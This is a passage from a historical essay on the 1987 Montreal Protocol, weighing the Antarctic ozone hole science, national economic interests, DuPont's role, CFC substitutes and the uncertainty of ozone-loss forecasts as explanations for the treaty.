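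The hole may also have mattered because of its timing. Parson reports that Patrick Szell, a British government lawyer who took part in the talks, observed that supporters of controls used periods of high public concern to speed up the talks, and that governments could not easily reverse the measures once concern had faded. Parson also reports the political scientist William Zartman's more general argument that environmental negotiations need a dramatic moment, preferably a crisis that draws attention without being a catastrophe. The ozone hole fit that description well because it opened each spring over an almost uninhabited continent.

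### Three explanations and two expeditions

By 1986 scientists had three main explanations for the hole:

- **Chlorine chemistry.** Chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone through reactions peculiar to the polar spring.
- **Air motion.** The circulation had changed, and ozone-poor air from below was rising into the stratosphere and pushing the ozone aside.
- **Solar activity.** An unusually active Sun around 1980 had created extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which sank over the pole and destroyed ozone. The hole would then close by itself as the Sun grew quieter.

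Only the first explanation gave governments a reason to restrict CFCs. The explanations also implied different things about the air over Antarctica, so measurements could distinguish between them. The air should contain a lot of nitrogen dioxide if the Sun was responsible, but very little if CFCs were, along with a lot of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's cycle.

Morris writes that 18 scientists from four institutions worked at McMurdo, the main American station, from August to November 1986. They found little nitrogen dioxide, which was strong evidence against the solar theory, and unusually high levels of chlorine compounds. They concluded that the chemistry of man-made halocarbons, the family that includes CFCs and halons, "probably plays an important role". The "probably" was fair because they had worked mainly from a single site, with instruments that measured upward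 through the whole atmosphere, and scientists who attributed the hole to air motion could still argue that chlorine was only part of the cause.

In 1987, a second expedition went to McMurdo while NASA led an aircraft campaign. One aircraft, a converted U-2 spy plane, could fly through the layer where ozone was disappearing. On flights in late August, its instruments measured high levels of chlorine monoxide inside the polar winds while most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September, ozone had fallen steeply in the same places where chlorine monoxide rose. The air-motion theory could not easily explain such a close match, or why the chlorine monoxide appeared first.

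### The chemistry missing from the 1974 theory

That cycle works best about 40 kilometres up, where strong sunlight supplies the free oxygen atoms it needs. Over Antarctica the ozone disappeared much lower, mostly between about 12 and 20 kilometres, where free oxygen atoms are scarce in early spring. Most of the chlorine at that height should also have been harmless, because other gases bind it into hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone.

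The missing step happens on the surface of clouds. In winter, as Burgess explains, a vortex of wind isolates the air over the South Pole, and it becomes so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. The two harmless compounds hardly react with each other in clear air, but on cloud particles they do:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles. This removes the nitrogen oxides that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. When the Sun returns, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide. So much of it builds up that its molecules start to react with one another:

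ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

The chlorine atoms can then destroy more ozone, and the cycle needs no free oxygen atoms. Bromine from halons speeds up the loss through a similar reaction between chlorine monoxide and bromine monoxide. Ozone falls through September to a minimum in mid-October. Later in the spring, the winds break up, the air warms, and ozone flows in from lower latitudes.

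The hole therefore needs chlorine, deep cold and sunlight together, which is why it opens over Antarctica in spring and why models built for the middle latitudes had not predicted it. The NOAA chemist Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, more than a year before the Montreal conference. Their explanation was still a proposal when governments signed the protocol. Solomon's definitive studies appeared in 1988, according to a textbook published by Macmillan.

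### Testing the claim by dates

The table sets the Antarctic evidence beside the treaty talks.

| Date | Antarctic evidence | Treaty talks |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | | Vienna conference sets 1987 as the target for a protocol |
| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the Halley losses | |
| 7 November 1985 | *New York Times* prints a satellite map | |
| August–November 1986 | First McMurdo expedition | State Department sets American aims (28 November) |
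| December 1986 | | Formal talks resume |
| 30 April 1987 | | Draft text contains a freeze and cuts of 20 and 30 per cent |
| 30 July 1987 | A New York university team reports "little doubt" that chlorine is directly involved | |
| August–September 1987 | Second expedition and aircraft campaign | Final talks and signing (8–16 September) |
| 30 September 1987 | NASA announces the first results | |

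The aircraft results cannot have influenced the signing, because NASA announced them two weeks after it. The hole also cannot explain why governments were negotiating or why they had chosen 1987 as their target. The two cuts in the April draft already added up to the 50 per cent that governments accepted in September, so even the New York team's July report came too late to shape the treaty's central figure. Any influence the hole had on that figure must have come through the 1985 paper, the satellite maps and the cautious findings from McMurdo.

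The discovery of the ozone hole may well have had some influence on governments. Before it, the United States had mainly wanted other countries to copy its ban on CFC spray cans. By November 1986, the State Department was asking for a freeze followed by cuts that might reach 95 per cent. This much bolder demand came eighteen months after the Halley paper and during the first expedition, which fits the view that the hole influenced it. But CFC production had also been growing again, NRDC's lawsuit had forced EPA to set a deadline, the international assessment had appeared, and American producers had begun to drop their opposition to controls. These changes came so close together that the order of events cannot show which of them moved the State Department.

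The final week before the signing is more informative. Governments that wanted to delay had an excellent excuse, because the largest investigation of the hole was under way and its first results were only weeks away. They signed anyway, which is good evidence that they did not think the hole had to be explained before they acted, though it may still have worried them.

### Whether the negotiators ignored the hole

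American officials later said they had deliberately kept the hole out of the talks because the whole treaty might have collapsed if they had based the case for controls on Antarctica and the cause had turned out to be natural. They argued instead from forecasts of gradual ozone loss around the world. Parson, in his history of the treaties, found that the records of the negotiations and the scientific advice given to delegates were consistent with their account.

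At least one journalist who favoured a strong treaty took the same view at the time. On 3 September 1987, Debora MacKenzie of *New Scientist* reviewed a television documentary about the hole. She called it a pity that the programme had started in Antarctica, because CFCs might not be the cause there.

The most direct evidence from inside a government is a background paper written for the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet body that reviewed the American negotiating position in 1987. The paper is in a White House folder, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). In two short paragraphs on the hole, officials wrote that its cause was "not established" and that its global implications, if any, were therefore unknown. They added that the observations could be consistent with the theory that man-made chlorine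 was responsible, but were "not proof" of it. In the same folder, the Council of Economic Advisers based its estimate of the benefits of controls on EPA's skin cancer forecasts, which used the ordinary models of ozone loss, so its case for the treaty did not depend on the hole.

The cabinet paper was not a neutral summary, however. It said that a build-up of ozone in a ring around Antarctica roughly offset the loss above the continent, which makes it sound as if the ozone had mostly moved rather than been lost. NASA scientists had reported the year before that October ozone in that ring had also fallen, by 20 per cent over seven years. The folder lists Watson among the three people due to give presentations to the council that day, so ministers could also question the man who knew the satellite maps best.

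Watson is also central to the evidence that the hole did influence governments. One delegate remembered him showing pictures of it at the beginning of the Montreal negotiations, and compared their effect to that of testimony a judge orders struck from the record after the jury has heard it. Watson told an interviewer that the size of the hole and its return every year had impressed delegates, particularly those from the European Community. Delegates could also have seen colour maps of the hole in *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the assessment they relied on. Reinstein's recollection of the talks also suggests that the hole had an influence.

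Litfin replies to the negotiators that people can keep a subject out of the formal argument and still have it on their minds. That is plausible, and the official records could hardly refute it, because they show which arguments delegates were willing to use, not what worried them. But her claim is also hard to test, since it would fit the records whether delegates discussed the hole openly or never mentioned it.

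The recollections also have problems. Most date from after scientists had shown that CFCs caused the hole, when it was easy to remember having taken it seriously. Watson had reason to think well of his own presentations, and Benedick had reason to play down the hole's influence. The evidence suggests that the hole did not start the negotiations or supply the figures used in them. It probably did make it harder to keep resisting controls, though nobody has measured how much harder.

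### Evidence that would separate the public from the delegations

The hole could have influenced the treaty by frightening voters, who then pressured their governments, or by persuading the delegates directly. Writers who stress the satellite images tend to assume it did both.

There is little evidence of public pressure. American public television broadcast a documentary on the hole in February 1987, and Swiss and French programmes covered it that spring. But newspapers and broadcasters gave ozone much less attention than the Chernobyl accident or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Even after two years of coverage, Americans polled soon after the signing ranked ozone low among environmental problems.

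To make the case properly, a historian would need polls, letters to ministers and counts of press coverage for each country, from before and after the first satellite map appeared in November 1985. If the case is right, governments should have changed their positions more where coverage was heavier. The historian could look for influence on delegates in diplomatic cables and negotiating instructions. The most telling evidence would be a record of a delegation citing the hole when it asked its government for new instructions soon after one of Watson's presentations.

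European government papers would provide the best test, because the European Community resisted controls before eventually giving way. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted controls before anyone knew about the hole, so it can at most have made them more ambitious. If a European government changed its position just after a briefing, while its press was paying little attention, that would suggest the hole influenced policy through the delegates. If it changed after a burst of alarming coverage, while its officials still thought the hole irrelevant, that would suggest the influence came through the public. If it moved only when its own CFC manufacturers did, the hole may have mattered very little.

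## The case that low costs and national interest moved governments

Governments may also have signed the Montreal Protocol because it was in their economic interest. On this view, the states that led the talks expected to save far more than they spent, and the treaty's trade rules then made it costly for other states to stay out.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, first published in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* in 2007, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) asks why the United States led the way on ozone but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. He argues that American officials expected the ozone treaty to bring their country huge benefits at little cost, and Kyoto to bring it little benefit at great cost. Respect for science or concern for future generations should have led to the same decision on both treaties, because in each case long-lived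 gases from many countries threatened harm that would be hard to reverse. European governments went from caution on ozone to enthusiasm on climate, so a lasting difference in concern for the environment does not explain the pattern either.

Two treaties are a small sample, and Sunstein does not claim that governments always follow such calculations. He argues that formal cost-benefit analysis influenced the Reagan administration, and that ordinary Americans made a rougher version of the same judgement, since they feared skin cancer and did not mind giving up spray cans.

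### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein takes his figures from the economist Scott Barrett, who took them from the US government. They appear in the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which accompanied the agency's final rule on CFCs. The table gives benefits and costs to the United States through 2075, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
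| International freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| International 50% cut in CFCs | 3,488 | 13 | 3,475 |
| The same cut plus a halon freeze (the Montreal Protocol) | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The protocol's limits, applied by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

To estimate the benefits of controls, EPA assumed that without them the use of CFCs and halons would grow until 2050 and then level off. It used an atmospheric model to project that this growth would destroy at least half the ozone layer by 2100. It estimated that this loss would cause nearly 179 million extra skin cancers among Americans born before 2075, 3.7 million of them fatal. It valued each death avoided at $3 million and discounted future sums at 2 per cent a year. Preventing skin cancer accounts for almost all of the total benefit, since the gains for crops, fisheries, ports and plastics come to $60 billion at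 most.

The $21 billion cost assumes that industry adopts cheaper methods quickly. EPA also modelled slower adoption, which raised the cost of its strictest option from $24 billion to $65 billion. When it used a discount rate of 6 per cent, the value of the cancer deaths avoided was still about 12 times the cost of the protocol. The treaty's benefits therefore appear to exceed its costs under almost any reasonable cost assumptions.

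These numbers do not easily explain the American demand for deep cuts. The first row shows that a freeze alone brought 93 per cent of the protocol's benefits, because most of the forecast damage came from future growth. Halving CFC use added $174 billion in benefits at a cost of $6 billion, which is still an excellent return, but a government guided by this table could have settled for a freeze and given up little of the total benefit.

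Sunstein's boldest claim, which rests on the last row, is that the United States was not in the prisoner's dilemma that economists often describe environmental treaties as solving. In such a dilemma, each country does better by continuing to pollute whatever the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had all stopped. The United States would have come out $1,352 billion ahead by cutting even if nobody else did. But the table has no row for the case in which everyone else cuts and the United States does not, so it cannot show whether the Americans would have been tempted to leave the cutting to others.

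Cutting alone would also have bought little except time. Sunstein reprints the ozone forecasts behind the dollar figures:

| Forecast loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, growing use elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100 as if no country had acted. The $1,373 billion is mainly the value to Americans of delaying that damage.

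EPA published this analysis in August 1988, eleven months after the signing, so it cannot have persuaded anyone in Montreal. But some officials already believed that a treaty's benefits would exceed its costs. In May 1987, President Reagan's economic advisers had put the benefits of the first steps at about 100 times their cost. There is less evidence that officials thought acting alone was good policy. In a cabinet background paper from the same month, held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, they wrote that the United States accounted for 27 per cent of world CFC use, too little for its cuts alone to make a significant difference to long-term emissions. One of their stated aims in seeking a treaty was to spare American industry the disadvantages of unilateral regulation.

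Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, did keep open the option of acting alone, both as a fallback and as a means of pressure. In draft Senate testimony in another White House folder, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330*, he wrote that if the talks failed, EPA would consider acting with like-minded countries or by itself, and would try to choose the measures that gave it the most leverage over everyone else. Sunstein's calculation shows that the threat would have been credible, which may have helped the American negotiators even if no one planned to carry it out.

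### How the trade rules made joining pay

Most countries had less to gain than the United States, and many could hope to benefit from the ozone layer while others paid to protect it. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), puts more weight than Sunstein does on how the protocol dealt with these countries. One of his concerns is leakage, the risk that when some countries restrict CFCs, production moves to countries that do not. The protocol banned trade in the chemicals with non-parties, which took away part of the market a non-party would have hoped to supply and cut off its imports from parties.

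An invented example shows how such a ban can change a country's choice. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each one that cuts CFCs pays 5 and prevents 2 in harm to every country, including itself. Without trade rules, a country loses 3 by cutting, whatever the others do, so all ten stay out. If all ten cut, each would avoid 20 in harm and pay 5, for a gain of 15.

Now suppose that members stop trading with non-members, and that each broken trading link lowers both sides' payoffs by 1. The table shows one country's payoff as it decides whether to join. It leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which the country receives either way.

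| Other countries already in | Payoff if it joins | Payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −9 | −3 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 |
| 7 | −5 | −7 |
| 9 | −3 | −9 |

When only three of the ten countries have joined, a fourth would be worse off joining, because it would pay for its cut and lose trade with the six still outside. Once seven have joined, the remaining countries are better off joining too. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, until all ten have joined and each gains 15, without any country becoming more generous or more worried about ultraviolet light.

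The example also shows why getting started is difficult, since the first few countries to join lose heavily. The protocol's two-thirds rule for entry into force reduced that difficulty because no government had to start with only a few partners.

American officials wrote in the cabinet paper that they wanted the trade rules to encourage countries to join and to stop non-parties from profiting at the expense of parties. As of May 1987, governments broadly agreed only on banning bulk imports of the chemicals from non-parties. They had not agreed on exports, products containing CFCs or products made with them, all of which the final text addressed in some form.

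This argument better explains why countries followed than why any of them led. In the example, some countries have to want the treaty before the trade ban can put pressure on the others, and the ban gives those first countries no reason to want it. The pressure was also not enough to bring in India and China, which joined only in the 1990s, after richer countries had agreed to help pay for the change. Sunstein notes that developing countries did not think cuts were worth the cost without such payments. He suggests this was partly because the skin cancers behind the American figures mainly threaten people with light skin. White House officials had made the same point in 1987.

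### Testing interests against national positions

The American case could be a coincidence. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, two political scientists, tried to find out whether interests predicted the positions of many countries at once. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) scores each country on its ecological vulnerability and on the cost of cutting its pollution. The two scores give four groups:

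| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of cuts** | Bystanders | Pushers |
| **High cost of cuts** | Draggers | Intermediates |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expected pushers to demand strict rules and draggers to resist them, with the other two groups in between. For ozone, they used skin cancer rates to measure vulnerability and expressed costs as a share of national income so that large and small economies could be compared. They used thresholds or averages to rate each country high or low on each measure, then compared the resulting groups with what each government had supported in the negotiations. They ran the same test on a European agreement to cut sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain.

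*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) reports that the predictions were "largely borne out" for ozone. They were less accurate for acid rain, where the pushers behaved as expected but countries in the other three groups were mostly passive, whatever their scores. The paper also reports that governments accepted stricter ozone rules as the cost of cuts fell, and that countries hoping to sell the replacement technology favoured stricter rules.

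Sprinz and Vaahtoranta wrote that they had too few countries for a regression to separate ultraviolet light from other causes of skin cancer, and they had no cancer rates for Austria and the Netherlands. With so few countries, changing one threshold can move a country into another group.

The countries that fit badly are among the most important. West Germany counts as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large reductions by the end of the talks. The United States had high vulnerability and high costs relative to other countries, which contradicts the usual summary that it led because its costs were low.

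The cabinet paper helps to explain why. By 1985, sprays accounted for only 3 per cent of the ozone-depleting potential of American CFC and halon use, because the 1978 ban had already removed most of them. The rest was in refrigeration, foams, solvents, fire extinguishers and other uses where substitution was harder. A country that still filled spray cans with CFCs could make much of a 50 per cent cut by giving up those sprays, as Americans had done nine years earlier. Some observers wanted the United States to demand equal percentage cuts calculated after every country had given up non-essential sprays, but others thought that countries with unrestricted sprays would never accept this.

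From 1983, the United States asked other countries to copy its spray-can ban. Cost more easily explains this request because, as Sunstein points out, it would have imposed new burdens on those countries and almost none on Americans. The deeper cuts the United States sought from late 1986 would cost its own industries money. Sunstein's account still holds because those costs were small beside the benefits EPA forecast, but that makes "low costs" a misleading description of what had changed.

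In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler treated cuts in CFC emissions as contributions to a good that everyone enjoys whether or not they pay for it. In theory, a country will make some cuts without any treaty, until a further cut would cost it more than it would gain. Sunstein cites their finding that many countries reduced emissions before the protocol took effect, and by more than it later required. If so, the treaty may largely have formalized what governments were already willing to do.

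That conclusion holds only if the early cuts were independent of the treaty, and Sunstein himself doubts that all of them were. Companies that expect a limit act before it takes effect. Once governments had signed the treaty in September 1987, anyone designing a refrigerator or a foam plant knew that CFCs would become scarcer, and six months later the Ozone Trends Panel gave them another reason to hurry. One would expect early cuts whether countries were acting on self-interest alone or preparing to obey the treaty.

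### DuPont and the American producers

A handful of chemical companies in a few industrial countries, led by DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs. With so few producers, one company could affect a government's position by changing its own. A company that gave up CFCs could also hope to sell the same customers a replacement.

DuPont began looking for replacements for CFCs after Molina and Rowland's paper. It dropped most of the work in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. That September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American makers and users of the chemicals, supported an international limit on their growth. DuPont backed international limits too, and on 24 March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

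Sunstein places DuPont's pledge to end production alongside its shift of 1986, but the eighteen months between them matter. Before the treaty, DuPont offered only to stop expanding, and it did not offer to leave the business until governments had signed.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported regulation because it stood to gain. CFCs had become a mature product with modest profits. International limits would push customers towards more expensive replacements, where DuPont's research could give it an advantage over its rivals. Sunstein thinks such a motive is likely. He cites DuPont's warning that without broad participation, other manufacturers would move production to countries outside the treaty. European officials also suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes.

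EPA found another way producers could profit. If a regulator limits the supply of CFCs and gives the production quotas to existing manufacturers, the price rises and the manufacturers keep the difference. The agency estimated that this would cost American CFC users an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000.

But the quota money would have rewarded DuPont for holding replacements back. On EPA's most pessimistic assumptions about how fast users could cut back, a two-year delay in introducing new chemicals would have increased these payments by more than $10 billion. EPA was worried enough to consider a fee to remove the incentive. Yet DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, which a company hoping to profit from their scarcity had no reason to do.

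There is also evidence against the idea that DuPont expected to dominate the new market. In early 1987 EPA convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from the United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany to study substitutes. According to draft testimony by Eileen Claussen, the EPA official in charge of the programme, the panel found that manufacturers could make the most promising substitutes with several technologies available around the world, ruled out a monopoly and predicted competitive prices. The panel could have been wrong about DuPont's lead, but it included people from industry, and a DuPont representative gave it price estimates.

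Whether DuPont's support for limits in 1986 was a clever commercial move depends partly on which price forecast its managers believed. EPA and others expected a freeze to do little for substitutes, because users would find cheaper ways to reduce their use of CFCs and the price would not rise far enough. They thought only a cut of 50 per cent or more would bring the new chemicals to market. If DuPont agreed with them and wanted to create a market for substitutes, it should have asked for deep cuts. By one industry estimate, however, a freeze would double or triple the price of CFCs within three years and quadruple it after seven, which would have made many substitutes competitive.

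The timing of DuPont's exit from CFCs also counts against Maxwell and Briscoe's argument. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify a dramatic reduction in CFCs. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and the company announced its withdrawal nine days later. DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop production if the evidence showed that CFCs were dangerous. Its managers may have been looking for a respectable time to make a profitable change, but they do not seem to have planned to announce it that month.

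A more modest version of the commercial argument fits the record better. By 1986 the NRDC lawsuit was forcing EPA towards a decision. If regulation was coming, American producers were better off with limits that also bound their foreign competitors. This made them more willing to accept a treaty, but it did not make them eager for a strict one.

### Substitutes that nobody could yet buy

American officials in 1987 were much less confident about substitutes for CFCs than many accounts suggest. According to these accounts, governments could agree that year because substitutes were ready. Sunstein comes close to this view when he attributes the change in industry's position to "significant progress in producing safe substitutes".

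The cabinet paper put the minimum time for bringing substitutes into commercial use at 5 to 10 years, probably closer to 10. The known production processes had low yields and left large waste streams, some of them toxic. Safety testing would take three or four years, and firms would probably not start it until they had settled on a process. Manufacturers might wait to see whether someone found a better process, and customers might wait for the safety results. Manufacturers then had to build plants, and customers had to redesign and test their products. DuPont estimated 5 to 6 years before it could sell the new compounds, not counting the time its customers would need to switch.

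DuPont also expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Claussen's draft gives prices per pound for the two leading candidates, now usually called HFC-134a and HCFC-123:

| CFC | Price in 1987 | Proposed substitute | DuPont's estimate at full production |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | $0.70 | HFC-134a | $2.00–4.00 |
| CFC-11 | $0.60 | HCFC-123 | $1.25–2.50 |

The effect depended on the product. Car and refrigerator makers told the panel they would prefer a chemical that required little redesign, even at several times the price, because the refrigerant was a small part of a machine's cost. Makers of rigid foam insulation feared they could not afford a large price increase.

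Chemists knew which molecules to make, but nobody could buy them in quantity. The panel blamed the slow progress on "the absence of a market for higher priced chemicals", not on any technical barrier. No firm would build a plant to make a refrigerant at $3 a pound while its competitors sold CFC-12 for 70 cents. The panel thought that only worldwide regulation would give companies enough incentive, and that the new chemicals could then be on sale within six years. On this evidence, industry needed the treaty before it would produce the substitutes, which is the reverse of the common account.

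Governments set a timetable that allowed for this. The first cut, of 20 per cent, was not due until almost six years after the signing. Thomas wrote in his draft testimony that the Reagan administration supported an automatic 50 per cent reduction over a longer period because it would give industry certainty and time to develop substitutes.

They also had good reason to think they could make the first cut cheaply without new chemicals. EPA's consultants had divided CFC and halon use into 81 applications and listed more than 600 ways to reduce it. Their early results suggested existing methods could cut current use by up to 30 per cent at about 15 cents a kilogram, a tenth of what the gas cost. Factories could use other gases to check car air conditioners for leaks. Hospitals could recycle the CFC-12 in their sterilisers, electronics firms could recapture their solvents, and food companies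 could switch from foam packaging to paper.

Claussen warned that firms would not take all of these opportunities and would face hidden costs. Her draft put the cumulative cost of a 30 per cent cut by 2000 at about $700 million. Less than two weeks later, the cabinet paper gave EPA's estimate as $3 billion to $4 billion. The two figures may not cover the same chemicals, but the gap shows how unsettled the estimates were. When governments signed, they could be fairly sure that the 20 per cent cut was affordable, but for the remaining cuts they were relying on the price range and date that industry had promised.

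### The forecast behind the benefits

A defender of the prediction can reply to Sunstein that the American interest in a treaty depended on believing it. In EPA's table, the costs are what companies would spend on recycling equipment and new chemicals. The benefits are the deaths avoided decades later if a model of the atmosphere was right. Someone who rejected Molina and Rowland's chemistry would have put the benefits at zero and the costs at $21 billion.

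EPA's 1988 analysis shows this dependence unusually clearly, because the agency left out the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel, which had arrived too late for full consideration. Scientists had by then measured ozone losses over populated latitudes, but the official economic case still rested on modelled losses and on effects in the very distant future. Sunstein gives a second set of figures, adapted from a 1997 Canadian study, in which the protocol prevents about 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide between 1987 and 2060. EPA estimated that it would prevent millions in the United States alone, but counted the full lifetimes of people born as late as 2074. Much of the difference comes from ozone losses that the model projected for the second half of the twenty-first century.

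Caring about those people is a moral choice as well as a calculation. Sunstein concedes that EPA's low discount rate reflects some altruism towards future generations, though he adds that these were future Americans. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta similarly concede that vulnerability alone may not move a government, because decision makers respond to a "scientifically informed perception" of the risk. In 1987 that perception came from the forecast, perhaps made more vivid by the ozone hole.

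This reply does not rule out national interest as an explanation. Governments with the same forecast still wanted different things, so the forecast alone cannot explain their disagreement. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's test suggests that differences in the cost of cuts, the risk of skin cancer and the position of national producers explain some of it. Sunstein also uses Kyoto as evidence. Scientists had forecast serious harm there too, but prominent economic studies suggested that the United States would pay more than it gained, and its government stayed out.

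## What the science could and could not say by September 1987

The benefits that American officials expected from the treaty depended on a forecast of ozone loss. Scientists had revised that forecast repeatedly since 1974, even as they became surer of the basic chemistry. The 1979 forecast was at least four times as high as the 1984 one. By September 1987 governments could be confident that CFCs were accumulating in the air and releasing chlorine in the stratosphere, but not about how much ozone would disappear, when, or over which parts of the world.

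### How the forecasts changed

Most forecasts used the same artificial scenario, in which industry went on releasing CFCs at the then-current rate forever. They estimated how much ozone would be missing once the atmosphere had fully adjusted, which would take more than a century.

| Forecast | Loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland, mid-1970s | 7–13% |
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1976 | 7.5% |
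| National Academy, 1979 | 16.5% |
| National Academy, 1982 | 5–9% |
| National Academy, 1984 | 2–4% |
| International assessment, published 1986 | 5–9% |

The first figure comes from *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the American magazine *Reason*. It covers the following hundred years, so it is not quite comparable with the rest. The next two come from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), a report for physicists. The last two come from *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues), the international assessment's chapter on forecasts.

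Even the people who made these forecasts drew cautious conclusions from them. In its 1976 report, the Academy advised the government to postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a university chronology. In 1979 its panel expected half of the 16.5 per cent loss within thirty years. Jacobs noted that the British government, in a report from about the same time, said scientists understood too little for such estimates to mean much.

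The best record of what moved the numbers comes from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its modellers repeated the same calculation almost every year, using the latest laboratory measurements of reaction rates. They did the same for a large imaginary fleet of high-flying aircraft, whose exhaust would add nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere. These are some of their results for the eventual change in total ozone:

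| Year of calculation | CFCs released at 1974 rates | Aircraft fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | | −10% |
| 1975 | −14% | |
| 1977 | −7% | |
| 1978 | | +4% |
| 1979 | −19% | |
| 1981 | −5% | −7% |
| 1984 | −4% | −12% |
| 1985 | −7% | −11% |

From 1977 the two forecasts tended to move in opposite directions. Johnston and colleagues trace this mainly to hydroxyl (OH), a highly reactive fragment of the water molecule. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, one of the compounds that keep it harmless:

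OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

It also locks up nitrogen dioxide as nitric acid:

OH + NO₂ → HNO₃

Models with more hydroxyl at about 25 kilometres had more active chlorine and less active nitrogen, so they predicted more ozone loss from CFCs and less from aircraft. When chemists remeasured the reactions that make and remove hydroxyl, both forecasts changed, even where the rates of the chlorine reactions stayed the same. The assessors wanted hydroxyl measured between 20 and 30 kilometres because the forecasts were so sensitive to it there.

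In 1988 EPA looked back at the Livermore results for CFCs and called them "relatively consistent", with an average loss of 12.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.8. The average means little, because each new run used better reaction rates than the one before and so superseded the earlier results. All three of the 1980s results in the table are also more than one standard deviation below the average. EPA had a better argument, which was that the forecast for CFCs on their own had never changed sign, even though new reaction rates had turned the aircraft forecast from a loss into a gain.

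For the 1986 assessment, six groups ran their own models with the same recommended reaction rates. If emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 stayed at 1980 levels, the models predicted ozone losses of 5 to 7 per cent, or 6 to 9 per cent when they included the effect of ozone changes on temperature. One of the six modellers worked for DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer. By the time the negotiators met, the company's own model had predicted that continued emissions would reduce ozone by 4.9 per cent.

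### Other gases and future growth

The standard case left out everything else people were adding to the air. Modellers who raised chlorine alone to 8 parts per billion, several times its level at the time, got ozone losses of about 3 to 9 per cent. They then doubled methane and carbon dioxide and raised nitrous oxide by a fifth, roughly where existing trends would lead in 75 years. The results ranged from a loss of 5.2 per cent to a gain of 0.2 per cent. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane turns loose chlorine back into hydrogen chloride.

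That is probably why Reason could report that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase, although the Academy still forecast a loss from CFCs alone. President Reagan's economic advisers listed the growth of other greenhouse gases as an uncertainty in their notes for the May 1987 cabinet meeting, because regulating those gases would make ozone loss worse.

The assumption about future CFC use mattered even more. EPA's notice in the Federal Register, which appeared three months after the signing, gives forecasts for three average rates of growth:

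| Year | Growth of 1.2% a year | Growth of 2.7% a year | Growth of 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 2030 | 2.6% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| 2050 | 4.3% | 12.3% | over 50% |
| 2075 | 7.0% | 39.9% | over 50% |

The first and last columns of figures differ by a factor of at least seven in 2075, only because of an economist's guess about how many refrigerators, foams and solvents people would buy. In 2000 they differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little for any instrument of the time to distinguish from natural variation. Nobody could have learned from the ozone record which path the world was on until well into the next century.

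The largest losses in this table are also partly due to the kind of model EPA used. A one-dimensional model treats the whole atmosphere as a single column of air. In several such models, ozone loss speeds up once there is nearly as much chlorine as reactive nitrogen in the stratosphere. In Harvard's model, adding 7 parts per billion of chlorine destroyed 2.9 per cent of the ozone, and adding 14 destroyed 17.8 per cent. Two-dimensional models, which also distinguish between latitudes, were newer and took much more computing to run. In one of them, doubling the added chlorine roughly doubled the loss, from 8.5 to 18 per cent. EPA's projected losses of over 50 per cent therefore look doubtful, but its model may well have understated the losses from moderate amounts of chlorine.

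The two-dimensional models also showed that a global average could be misleading. With about 7 parts per billion of added chlorine, the same model predicted a winter loss of about 4 per cent over the equator and 17 per cent at 56 degrees north, the latitude of Edinburgh. The models all predicted greater losses towards the poles, but they differed on how much greater.

### How the models compared with the real atmosphere

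The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and regulation, prepared the background paper for the May 1987 cabinet meeting. The copy in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library has a short section on how good the models were, which begins with their failures. Above 35 kilometres, instruments measured as much as 30 to 50 per cent more ozone than the models calculated. The models also had errors in temperature, the distribution of nitrogen compounds and sensitivity to chlorine.

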